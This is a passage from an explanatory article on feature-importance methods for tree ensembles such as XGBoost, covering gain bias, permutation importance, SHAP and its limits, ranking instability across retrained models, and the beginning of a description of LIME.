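Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) measured this bias in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random sample of the rows, then combines the trees' predictions. Its Gini importance is the counterpart of XGBoost's total gain. The researchers simulated 1,000 datasets of 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. No feature was related to the outcome, so all five should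 have scored the same, but Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

They then made the outcome depend on the two-category feature alone, with a 70% chance of "yes" in one category and 30% in the other. Its average Gini importance was only slightly higher than when it had been useless, and the measure did not identify it as the relevant feature. The forest could split a feature's categories into any two groups, which allows one possible split for two categories, seven for four and more than 500,000 for twenty.

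Zhou and Hooker (2019) note in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* that the inventors of the standard tree algorithm had noticed this bias by 1984. Zhou and Hooker explain it as a form of overfitting, because the algorithm picks a split that looks good on the training data, and the importance score then measures the split's quality on the same data.

In one of Zhou and Hooker's tests, only one of ten features, which had two possible values, carried any information, and its signal was weak. The standard importance score ranked it about fourth on average in forests of depth 3, but last in all 100 repetitions with forests of depth 10, because deep trees have many small groups in which useless features can fit noise. When Zhou and Hooker included held-out data in the calculation, the feature's average rank in the deep forests improved to between 1.5 and 1.7. They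 also added a column of random numbers to census data on income. The standard score ranked this column third of 14 features, while its corrected score was close to zero.

### Correcting the bias in boosted trees

*Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2023) analyses the same problem in boosted trees. It proves that without a penalty $\lambda$, a split's gain on the training data can't be negative, because dividing a group and giving each part its own best value can't worsen the fit to that group. Under squared error, even a random split on a useless feature has an expected gain equal to the variance of the errors in the group, or roughly one patient's typical squared error. A positive $\lambda$ can push the gain of a useless split below zero, but XGBoost searches for the best split, and a feature with many thresholds has many chances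 to produce one that still has a positive gain.

Their correction, unbiased gain, changes the score of a group from $G^2/H$ to

$$G \cdot \frac{G'}{H'}$$

where $G$ comes from the training data, and $G'$ and $H'$ come from an equal number of held-out cases in each group. If the feature is useless, the ratio $G'/H'$ has the same expected value $m$ on the left, on the right and in the undivided group. The expected gain is then proportional to $m(G_{\text{left}} + G_{\text{right}} - G_{\text{old}})$, which is zero because the two parts add up to the whole. Simply recalculating the usual loss on held-out data would overcorrect and give useless features negative scores on average.

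In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a two-valued feature had a small real effect, while a six-category feature and a continuous one had none. Ordinary gain ranked both useless features above the useful one, but unbiased gain ranked the useful one first. Nembrini, König and Wright had already published a fast correction for random forests in *The revival of the Gini importance?* (2018).

The bias can be very large in boosted trees. In *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, Adler and Painsky (2021) simulated 6,000 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, all uninformative. In LightGBM, an alternative to XGBoost, the features with 50 and 100 categories together received almost 90% of the gain. When they made only the ten-category feature informative, it received just 42% of the gain. They did not test XGBoost because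 it would have needed a separate yes-or-no column for each category and taken too long to run.

Li and Melikechi (2026) included XGBoost in *Just add noise* and explained how the bias divides importance between features. In their main example, the outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and random noise, all with the same variance. The two features matter equally, but in fully grown trees the continuous one receives two-thirds of the importance and the other one-third. A branch can split on the two-valued feature only once, so that feature receives only the third that comes from its own variance. The continuous feature receives the rest because only it can be used for the remaining splits, including those that fit the noise.

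Their remedy is to add a tiny random number to each categorical value, so that all features offer the same number of possible splits. They tested it on simulated datasets with 25 continuous and 25 two-valued features, of which ten mattered. In the simplest setting, a random forest ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one 80% of the time without the added noise and 94% with it. For XGBoost, the figures were 86% without the noise and 84% with it, so it seems to suffer less from the bias and benefit less from the remedy. A likely reason is that XGBoost normally limits the depth of its trees.

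XGBoost is also affected, though. Li and Melikechi also added a shuffled, and therefore useless, copy of each feature to a thyroid dataset with 25 features. A selection procedure that used XGBoost's scores chose 2.7 of these copies on average, all of them continuous. With the added noise, it chose 0.3 on average.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ignores the trees' structure and looks only at predictions. The analyst runs the finished model on a set of cases and records its error, then shuffles one feature's column so that each case receives a value from a random case, and runs the model again. The rise in error is the feature's importance:

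$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,l\big(y_i, f(\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{shuffled } j})\big) - l\big(y_i, f(\mathbf{x}_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $l$ is the loss and $n$ is the number of cases. Analysts do not retrain the model. Because each shuffle is random, they usually average over several. Adler and Painsky used twenty.

Both fever-and-cough models have no error before shuffling. Shuffling cough in the original model gives each patient the wrong value half the time. For the two patients with a fever, a wrong value changes the prediction by 80, so their expected squared error is $80^2/2 = 3{,}200$. For the two without a fever, it changes nothing. The average over all four patients is 1,600, and shuffling fever gives the same result. In the changed model, a wrong value for cough changes the prediction by 90 for patients with a fever and by 10 for those without, so cough's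 importance rises to 2,050 while fever's stays at 1,600, regardless of the order of the splits.

Permutation importance depends on which data the analyst shuffles. On training data, it reflects everything the model has learned, including noise, while on held-out data it measures how much the feature helps with new cases. The patient ID would have a high score on the training data because the model relies on it completely, but a score near zero on new patients with random IDs, for whom the model is equally wrong before and after shuffling. Permutation on held-out data gave Adler and Painsky's informative feature a share of 95.4%, while gain gave it 42%. A large gap between a feature's training and held-out scores is a useful sign of overfitting. Adler and Painsky found such a gap for a resource ID with 7,518 categories in data on employees' access requests, and LightGBM predicted better without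 that feature.

Permutation importance can still be very noisy on small datasets. In the simulations by Strobl and colleagues, useless features scored about zero on average, but the scores varied much more for features with many categories. The informative feature ranked first in 92.8% of the datasets when it shifted the chance of "yes" to 70% or 30%, but in only 19.4% when it shifted the chance to 55% or 45%, which is no better than picking one of the five features at random.

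Correlated features cause more serious trouble. Take the clinic with two scales again, and suppose that the readings $w_1$ and $w_2$ have a standard deviation of 10 kg and the true risk score is twice the patient's weight. Three of the formulas that gave nearly the same predictions then have very different permutation importances:

| Formula | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| $2w_1$ | 800 | 0 |
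| $w_1 + w_2$ | 200 | 200 |
| $5w_1 - 3w_2$ | 5,000 | 1,800 |

These numbers correctly describe the effect of shuffling a column, but shuffling creates impossible patients, such as one who weighs 60 kg on one scale and 90 kg on the other. In Adler and Painsky's example, shuffling a gender column can produce a pregnant man. The training data contains no such cases, so a tree ensemble's predictions for them depend on where it placed splits to fit other patients. Zhou and Hooker cite several critics who object to permutation for this reason.

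*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) found that ordinary permutation favours correlated features, and proposed a conditional version that shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of the features it is correlated with. This keeps most altered cases realistic, but the score now measures what a feature adds once those other features are known. Each scale would therefore score close to zero, although the model clearly depends on weight.

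Which version is better depends on the purpose. The simulation study *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* confirmed that correlated features get higher importance scores when they are related to the outcome. It also points out that this can be useful in genetics, where a cluster of correlated markers with high scores may help to locate the variant that matters.

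### SHAP values

SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divide a single prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. The calculation starts from the model's average output and reveals the patient's features one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the change in the expected output when it is revealed. Because this change depends on the order in which the features are revealed, a feature's SHAP value is the average change over all possible orders.

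In the original model, the average risk is 20. For the patient with both symptoms, learning about either one raises the expected risk to 40, because half of the patients with that symptom have a risk of 80 and half have 0. Learning about the other raises it to 80. In the changed model, the average risk is 25. Learning about fever alone raises the expected risk to 45, learning about cough alone raises it to 50, and learning about both raises it to 90.

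| Order | Fever, original | Cough, original | Fever, changed | Cough, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Cough first | 40 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The two symptoms have the same effect in the original model, so their SHAP values are equal. In the changed model, cough's value rises by 5 and fever's stays the same. In each model, the two values add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average, which is $80 - 20 = 60$ in the original model and $90 - 25 = 65$ in the changed one.

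With $M$ features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Lundberg and colleagues defend this rule with a uniqueness result. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, with $f(S)$ defined in this way, only SHAP values satisfy three conditions: the numbers add up to the prediction, features with missing values are assigned zero, and the method is consistent. They also asked 34 people, who were not selected for expertise, to divide the 60 points in the original model between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is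 weak support for the rule and only covers a tree with two features.

A global ranking can use the average size of each feature's SHAP values, ignoring the sign. For the fever-and-cough models, it agrees with permutation importance about cough, and total gain does not:

| Measure | Fever, original | Cough, original | Fever, changed | Cough, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 1,600 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,500 |
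| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Average size of SHAP values | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

The number of sets $S$ doubles with every extra feature, so calculating the formula directly takes too long for a large model. Lundberg and colleagues developed Tree SHAP, an exact method for trees that tracks all the sets at once while moving down each tree. Tree SHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

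### What SHAP values can't show

SHAP values describe the model, including whatever noise it has learned. In Adler and Painsky's simulation with one informative feature, SHAP gave that feature only 55.3% of the importance in LightGBM, compared with 42% from gain and 95.4% from permutation on held-out data. The low SHAP figure may be an accurate description of the model, because an overfitted model does use the useless features, but it is wrong as a measure of how useful the features are. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a pessimistic version of SHAP that lowers the scores of features whose apparent importance is unstable. It reduced the credit for useless many-valued features, but its developers don't expect it to remove the whole bias.

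Correlation is a problem here too. If the model's formula is $2w_1$, the second scale's reading, $w_2$, can still be used to predict $w_1$ almost exactly, so learning $w_2$ changes the expected output. When the credit is averaged over both orders of learning the readings, the second scale gets about half of it, although the formula doesn't use $w_2$. Tree SHAP estimates the expected outputs from the trees' own branches, so it gives no credit to a feature that no tree splits on. But Adler and Painsky note that it can still give credit to features that have no influence on the prediction.

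A more basic limit is that a SHAP value does not show how the prediction would change if the feature changed. Suppose a model predicts risk from blood pressure alone. It predicts a risk of 20 for a patient with a pressure of 140, and around that pressure the predicted risk rises slightly as pressure rises. Because blood pressure is the only feature, its SHAP value is the whole difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average. If the average is 10, the SHAP value is +10. If the model predicts much higher risks for patients with very different pressures, so that the average is 30, the SHAP value is −10. The model behaves identically around 140 in both cases, so the sign does not show whether lowering this patient's pressure would lower the predicted risk.

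*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP, has this weakness. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, and linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's part of the model. Under any such method, a model can combine any behaviour near a given patient with any attribution. The proof keeps the model fixed near the patient and changes it elsewhere until the attribution has the desired value.

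The theorem limits how reliably someone can use the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. The probability of a correct answer that they can guarantee for every rising model, plus the probability they can guarantee for every falling model, is at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a medical study that took SHAP-style values near zero as evidence that some entry criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on the trial's results, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the values.

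This is a worst-case result, and SHAP gives the right direction for some simple models, such as linear ones when the patient's value is above the average. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of simple one-variable curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments with neural networks trained on real data, SHAP was close to random guessing at finding the direction in which to change a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it.

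The theorem doesn't strictly apply to XGBoost's trees, because its proof requires models that can form continuous functions out of straight-line pieces, and trees produce steps. But the blood-pressure example works just as well with steps, so there is little reason to trust the sign more for trees.

SHAP did well in a test that suits it better. Lundberg and colleagues trained XGBoost to rate the sentiment of tweets about airlines. They then took the feature with the most negative attribution and replaced its value with the one from another tweet chosen at random. SHAP values were better than gain, split count and permutation at finding the feature whose replacement raised the rating most. This replacement resembles the comparison with the average that defines a SHAP value, unlike a small change to one patient's blood pressure. For such a small change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running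 the model again with different values. An analyst could enter a blood pressure of 130 instead of 140 and read the new risk.

### Direction and cause

Gain, cover, split count and permutation importance don't show the direction of a feature's effect. Blood pressure can have a high score whether high pressure raises the risk, lowers it, or does either depending on age. In some models, the effect has no single direction. If patients are at risk only when they have either a fever or a cough but not both, a fever raises the risk for patients without a cough and lowers it for patients with one.

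Plotting a feature's SHAP values against its actual values for many patients can reveal such patterns. When Lundberg and colleagues did this for an XGBoost model of mortality over 20 years, they found that blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority of people with high readings, and that the effect was stronger in the young. An importance chart with a single bar for blood pressure would not have shown either pattern.

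None of these measures can identify real-world causes, because they all describe a model that has learned only which things occur together. In Lipton's pneumonia example, perfectly accurate importance scores and plots would show that the model relies on asthma and that asthma lowers the predicted risk. They would not show that patients with asthma had a lower risk because they received more aggressive treatment.

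## Why can the ranking change when the model is retrained?

XGBoost often chooses between equally good splits, and its choice can reverse the ranking. In the fever-and-cough data, either symptom could be the first split in the tree, and whichever came second got twice as much total gain. Both trees make the same predictions, so comparing their accuracy can't show which ranking is right. Permutation importance and SHAP values avoid this problem because they give the two symptoms equal scores in both trees.

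Exact ties are rare in larger datasets, but tiny differences between samples can have the same effect. Suppose that out of 400 patients, 100 have both symptoms, 100 have neither, 99 have only a fever and 101 have only a cough. As before, the risk is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest. The first split gains 161,608 if it uses fever and 158,408 if it uses cough, so XGBoost splits on fever first. The cough split below it then gains 318,392, which ranks cough first by total gain. In a sample with 101 fever-only patients and 99 cough-only patients, XGBoost would split on cough first, and fever would rank first with about twice cough's total gain.

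Retraining often changes the ranking. According to XGBoost's documentation, the library can train each tree on a random selection of columns and a random sample of rows, drawn once per boosting round. A number called the seed determines these draws, so a new seed produces different samples and usually a different model. Adding new patients to the training data or changing the settings can also change the model.

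### The Rashomon effect

Correlated features cause ranking reversals in other importance measures too. In the clinic with two scales, one model might split only on the first scale's reading and another only on the second's. The models predict almost equally well, but only the second would fail if the second scale broke. Total gain, permutation importance and Tree SHAP would all rank the first scale higher in the first model and the second scale higher in the other.

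In *Understand your dataset with XGBoost*, Chen, He and colleagues describe how boosting and random forests treat correlated features differently. If two features are perfectly correlated, about half the trees in a random forest use each one, so the two share the importance. In boosting, once the trees have learned something from one feature, little remains to learn from the other, so all the importance should go to a single feature, though they note that it is not always so simple in practice. They see this concentration as an advantage because the information gets one high score instead of several diluted ones. But readers have to look for the correlated features themselves, since the ranking does not show that another feature could have come first.

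Many different models can have almost the same error. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same events. Choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression means comparing about 140,000 combinations, and many may come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrates this with three such equations that have almost no variables in common. In his experiments with decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate.

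Later work confirms that importance rankings can vary this much. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared ten models of nearly identical accuracy and found a feature that ranked first in one and 11th out of 20 in another. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), researchers have proved in specific cases that noisy data tend to allow more good models. This matters most to people who want to learn about the world from a model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that if many models fit equally well, the data can't show which one describes the process that generated the data.

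### Does the first choice reinforce itself?

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that boosting makes the problem worse. When the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it removes part of the signal they share. They propose that the remaining errors then give a slight advantage to the feature the tree used, so later trees tend to split on it again. Over thousands of trees, this "first-mover bias" could turn an arbitrary first choice into a large difference in importance.

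They illustrate the idea with two features, $A$ and $B$, which both have variance 1 and have correlation $\rho$. The target is $y = A + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Instead of growing trees, each step fits a straight line to the remaining errors using a single feature, and adds the result to the model after multiplying it by the learning rate $\eta$. If the first step uses $A$, the best slope is 1, and the remaining error is

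$$r = y - \eta A = (1-\eta)A + \varepsilon$$

A feature's gain at the next step is its squared covariance with this error:

$$\text{Gain}(A) = (1-\eta)^2, \qquad \text{Gain}(B) = \rho^2(1-\eta)^2$$

The ratio is $1/\rho^2$, or about 1.23 at a correlation of 0.9, so the next step uses $A$ again.

But this calculation doesn't show that $A$ gained an advantage from being chosen first. The target depends only on $A$, so $A$ was already ahead before the first step, when the gains were 1 and $\rho^2$, in the same ratio as afterwards. If the first step had used $B$ instead, the ratio would have risen to about 1.44 with $\eta = 0.3$. The ratio also gets closer to 1 as the correlation rises, although first-mover bias is supposed to be worst for highly correlated features.

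An arbitrary first choice matters most when both features are equally relevant, for example when $y = (A+B)/2 + \varepsilon$. After a step on $A$, the gain of $B$ is then higher by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-\eta\rho}{1-\eta}\right)^2$$

which is about 1.09 for $\eta = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The next step would use $B$, and the two features would end up with similar importance. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified version alternates in this case. They attribute the bias in real XGBoost models to features of tree boosting that the calculation leaves out, namely splits at thresholds, trees with several levels, and column subsampling. The case for first-mover bias therefore depends on experiments.

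One experiment tested the idea fairly directly, using a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9, so each should have received 20% of the group's importance. In a single XGBoost model, the top feature's share kept growing with the number of trees. The share stayed flat when the same number of trees was divided among independently trained models and the results were averaged.

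### How much do the rankings change?

For their main comparison, Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases with 50 features in ten groups of five. They ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values and repeated the procedure 50 times with new data. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the 50 rankings, where 1 means all the rankings are identical.

The researchers compared four ways of ranking features. The usual approach is to try 30 combinations of settings and explain the most accurate model. Another is to train one very large model with about 15,000 trees. The third averages the SHAP values of 30 models that differ only in their random seeds. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 models with random settings, discards the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values.

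| Method | Stability, uncorrelated features | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Prediction error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Average over 30 seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

Correlation made the single tuned model less stable but hardly affected the averages. The differences look small partly because some groups mattered far more than others, which made much of the ranking easy to reproduce. Agreement on the top five features varied much more, from about 0.55 for the tuned model to 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for the average over seeds.

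The very large model is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than Caraker and colleagues suggest. Its stability was 0.020 lower than the tuned model's at a correlation of 0.9, but it was also 0.017 lower when the features were uncorrelated and this bias was absent. It also predicted worse, so overfitting may explain much of its instability. Its result on real superconductor data is more persuasive, because its stability there was only 0.721, compared with 0.840 for the tuned model, although its predictions were almost as good.

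On three real datasets, the benefit of averaging ranged from negligible to very large:

| Dataset | Best tuned model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The breast cancer data contain 30 measurements of cells, and 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9, since a cell's radius, perimeter and area all reflect its size. Every run used the same patients but repeated the search for the best settings. The stability of 0.376 therefore reflects changes in the settings as well as the seed, and changing only the seed might have less effect. Searching through 200 combinations instead of 30 lowered the stability further, to 0.339. A published ranking from a tuned model can vary with both the seed and the chosen settings.

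These figures are all for SHAP rankings, and the stability of gain rankings could be different. The same problem should affect gain, because a feature gets gain only when trees split on it. Chen and colleagues describe the same concentration of importance on one of two correlated features in XGBoost's own scores. Gain can also change when the predictions don't, as it did for fever and cough, so it is probably no more stable than SHAP.

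Permutation importance doesn't solve the problem either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast cancer data and counted a pair of features as unstable if its order changed more than 10% of the time. They found that 41% of pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance.

### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

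*The Attribution Impossibility* also contains a theorem about what any ranking can achieve when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature is more important in the model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

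The theorem assumes that for any two features in a collinear group, training could produce a model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a ranking of the two scales in the clinic is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it puts one scale on top, say the first, and stability keeps that scale on top for every model. But by assumption, the second scale is more important in some model, and a faithful ranking has to put the second scale on top for that model.

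The argument therefore depends on the assumption, which is reasonable when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns would leave their relationship with the outcome unchanged. For any model that relies mainly on the first feature, there is then an equally accurate model that relies just as heavily on the second. If training has no built-in preference for either column, it can produce either model.

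Correlated features are likely to swap places in the ranking only if their importance is also similar. In a set of real loan data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the researchers found no instability. In the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and they swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and they swapped in only 2%. Some of this variation came from using different patients to train and test each model. When the researchers kept both sets of patients the same, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

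The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who only wants to describe one finished model. With a fixed model and a fixed method of calculation, the ranking is reproducible. If every form of random sampling is off, the ranking stays the same even when XGBoost is retrained on the same data. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models this way with different seeds and got the same ranking every time. The conflict arises when someone treats one model's ranking as a fact about the data, or expects it to stay the same after the next update.

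### Which results need stronger assumptions?

Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem requires no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. They also used Lean to derive how unequal the importance of correlated features should be in boosted trees, but that result depends on additional axioms about how the trees behave.

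The main axioms concern how often the trees split on each feature. In a model with $T$ trees, the feature that goes first is supposed to receive $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits, and every other feature in its group $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. Another axiom makes importance proportional to the number of splits. Dividing one count by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{importance of the first feature}}{\text{importance of another in the group}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

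At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the split-count ratios measured in XGBoost models were 1.30 for trees of depth 3, 1.90 for depth 6 and 2.49 for depth 10. Lean can confirm that the formula follows from the axioms, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction and fit a corrected version to trees with a single split. For ordinary XGBoost models, the measured ratios are a better guide.

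### How common are unstable rankings?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how often this matters. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the seed, and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if the order of at least one such pair was different in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 to 99.

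The survey shows that some instability is very common, but it doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's introduction that the most important feature usually changes. A dataset counts as unstable if it has just one unstable pair of features, even if both are near the bottom of the ranking. Larger datasets have many more pairs, so they are more likely to have at least one that is unstable.

The 68% estimate could be too low or too high. The researchers call it conservative, and they are right that 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. But by their calculation, a pair whose order changes in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. In a dataset with dozens of such pairs, at least one would probably cross it.

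Instability can also affect explanations of individual predictions. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, 43% of rejected applicants got a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models was used. That could be a serious problem for lenders who have to give reasons for refusing credit.

### Averaging over retrained models

The simplest remedy is to train several models with different seeds, calculate each feature's importance in each model, and average the results. Random row or column sampling must be on, or the models may all be identical. If the first scale ranks higher in some models and the second in others, averaging brings their importances closer together. Breiman suggested combining many competing models as one possible fix. Here only the explanations have to be combined, so the clinic can keep using its original model.

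Averaging reduces random variation but rarely produces an exact tie. Two interchangeable features might end up with scores of 0.31 and 0.30, and ranking them by that difference would still be arbitrary. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend a test for each pair of correlated features. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference in importance across $M$ models and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, the analyst calculates

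$$Z = \frac{|\bar{\Delta}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

and reports a tie if $Z$ is below 1.96. They suggest starting with five models and training at least 25 if any pair fails the test. It also helps to report the combined importance of the group, which should be more stable than the order within it.

Some pairs need many more models. Getting the order right 95% of the time takes about $2.71\,s^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance. For worst perimeter and worst area, the difference is only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives 120 models. With averages over 25 models, this pair still changed order 30% of the time. The paper reports no changes for averages over 50, but the researchers trained only 50 models, so they were probably comparing an average with itself.

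Reporting ties makes the ranking incomplete. Five tied features have 120 possible orders, and the averaged ranking doesn't specify one. This loses little information if the features really are interchangeable, because retraining would have changed their order anyway.

Losing fidelity to the model in use can be more serious. If the clinic's model uses only the first scale, importance scores averaged over many models may show both scales as equally important. Staff would have no warning that a fault in the first scale could ruin every prediction. Anyone checking a deployed model therefore needs that model's own scores and a note on which parts of the ranking are unstable.

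Averaging can also assign importance to a feature that has no effect of its own. Caraker and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on one feature, and added a second that was only correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant feature received 6.8% of the importance in the single tuned model, 7.4% in the average over seeds and 8.9% with DASH. At 0.95, it received 17.3% with DASH. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the models share, such as a bias in gain towards features with many values.

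Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, raise a broader objection to Breiman's suggestion. Many different ensembles may fit the data equally well, so combining models could replace ambiguity between models with ambiguity between ensembles. The experiments answer this only in part. Averages over different seeds agree much more than single models do, but they still depend on the training method. In the simulations with a correlation of 0.9, random forests were as stable as DASH overall, with a score of 0.978, but their predictions were much worse and their agreement on the top five features was only 0.375.

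An alternative is to study the Rashomon set, which is all the models nearly as accurate as the best one, and report how much each feature's importance varies among them. *VAR* (2025) notes that researchers can now list the whole set for single decision trees and for additive models, which sum separate effects of the features. It mentions no such method for large boosted ensembles. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) finds that even importance measures based on the whole set can be unstable, and proposes a more stable version.

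Many research groups have found that rankings vary between good models, but the specific claims about first-mover bias and DASH rest mainly on experiments by the three researchers who proposed them. DASH was not consistently better than simpler methods. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models without selecting for diversity reached a stability of 0.976, compared with 0.964 for DASH. For most users, averaging over seeds and reporting ties seems a sensible place to start.

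## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

An importance ranking describes a whole model, but a doctor usually wants to know what mattered for one patient. LIME estimates this by making thousands of altered copies of the patient's record and running the model on each one. It then fits a short weighted sum to the outputs and presents the terms of that sum as the explanation.

### Describing the input in on-off parts

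Many models take inputs that are hard for people to interpret. A text classifier may represent each word by a long list of numbers, and an image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe each input in two ways. The original version, $x$, is the input the model takes. The readable version, $x'$, is a list of $d'$ ones and zeros, each recording whether a recognisable part of the input is present.

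LIME turns off parts of a text by deleting words, and parts of an image by painting patches of similar neighbouring pixels grey. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction to the method, uses the example of a photograph that a neural network classified as a tree frog. The patches that most raised the probability of "tree frog" showed the frog's face. The network also gave some probability to "pool table", and the explanation for that label highlighted the frog's eyes and hands, which look a little like billiard balls on green cloth.

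For data in a table, the LIME software counts a column as on when the altered copy has the same value as the patient, or a value in the same range, and as off otherwise. It can't turn a column off by deleting the value, because every patient has an age, for example.

The choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The brown tint covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain the label.

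### Making the copies and weighting them

The input being explained has all its parts on. To make a perturbed sample $z'$, LIME chooses at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones. Copies of a 100-word text with about five words left are therefore as common as copies with about 95. LIME turns each $z'$ back into an input $z$ that the model can process, such as a shortened text, and records the output $f(z)$. For a classifier, this is normally the probability of one class. If there are several classes, LIME explains each separately.

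Many of these copies barely resemble the original. LIME keeps them but gives them less weight, using an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original and the copy, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The original has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. If LIME calculates this distance from the on-off lists, it equals $1-\sqrt{k/d'}$ when $k$ of the $d'$ words remain. A copy with 81 of 100 words left has a distance of 0.1, and one with 25 left has a distance of 0.5. With a kernel width of 0.25, their weights are 0.85 and 0.02. A larger width gives the distant copy more weight, which can change the explanation.

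### What LIME minimises

LIME now looks for a simple model that imitates the black box on the heavily weighted copies. Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\,\big[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)\,\big]$$

- $f$ is the black-box model, and $g$ is a candidate surrogate model from a family $G$ of simple models.
- $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, where the kernel $\pi_x$ defines "near".
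- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of terms in a sum.
- "argmin" means the $g$ that makes the total smallest, and $\xi(x)$, the explanation, is that $g$.

In their version of LIME, $G$ contains only linear models, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$. Each part has a weight, and the surrogate's output is the sum of the weights of the parts that are on. The measure of bad imitation is a weighted squared error over the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of perturbed samples:

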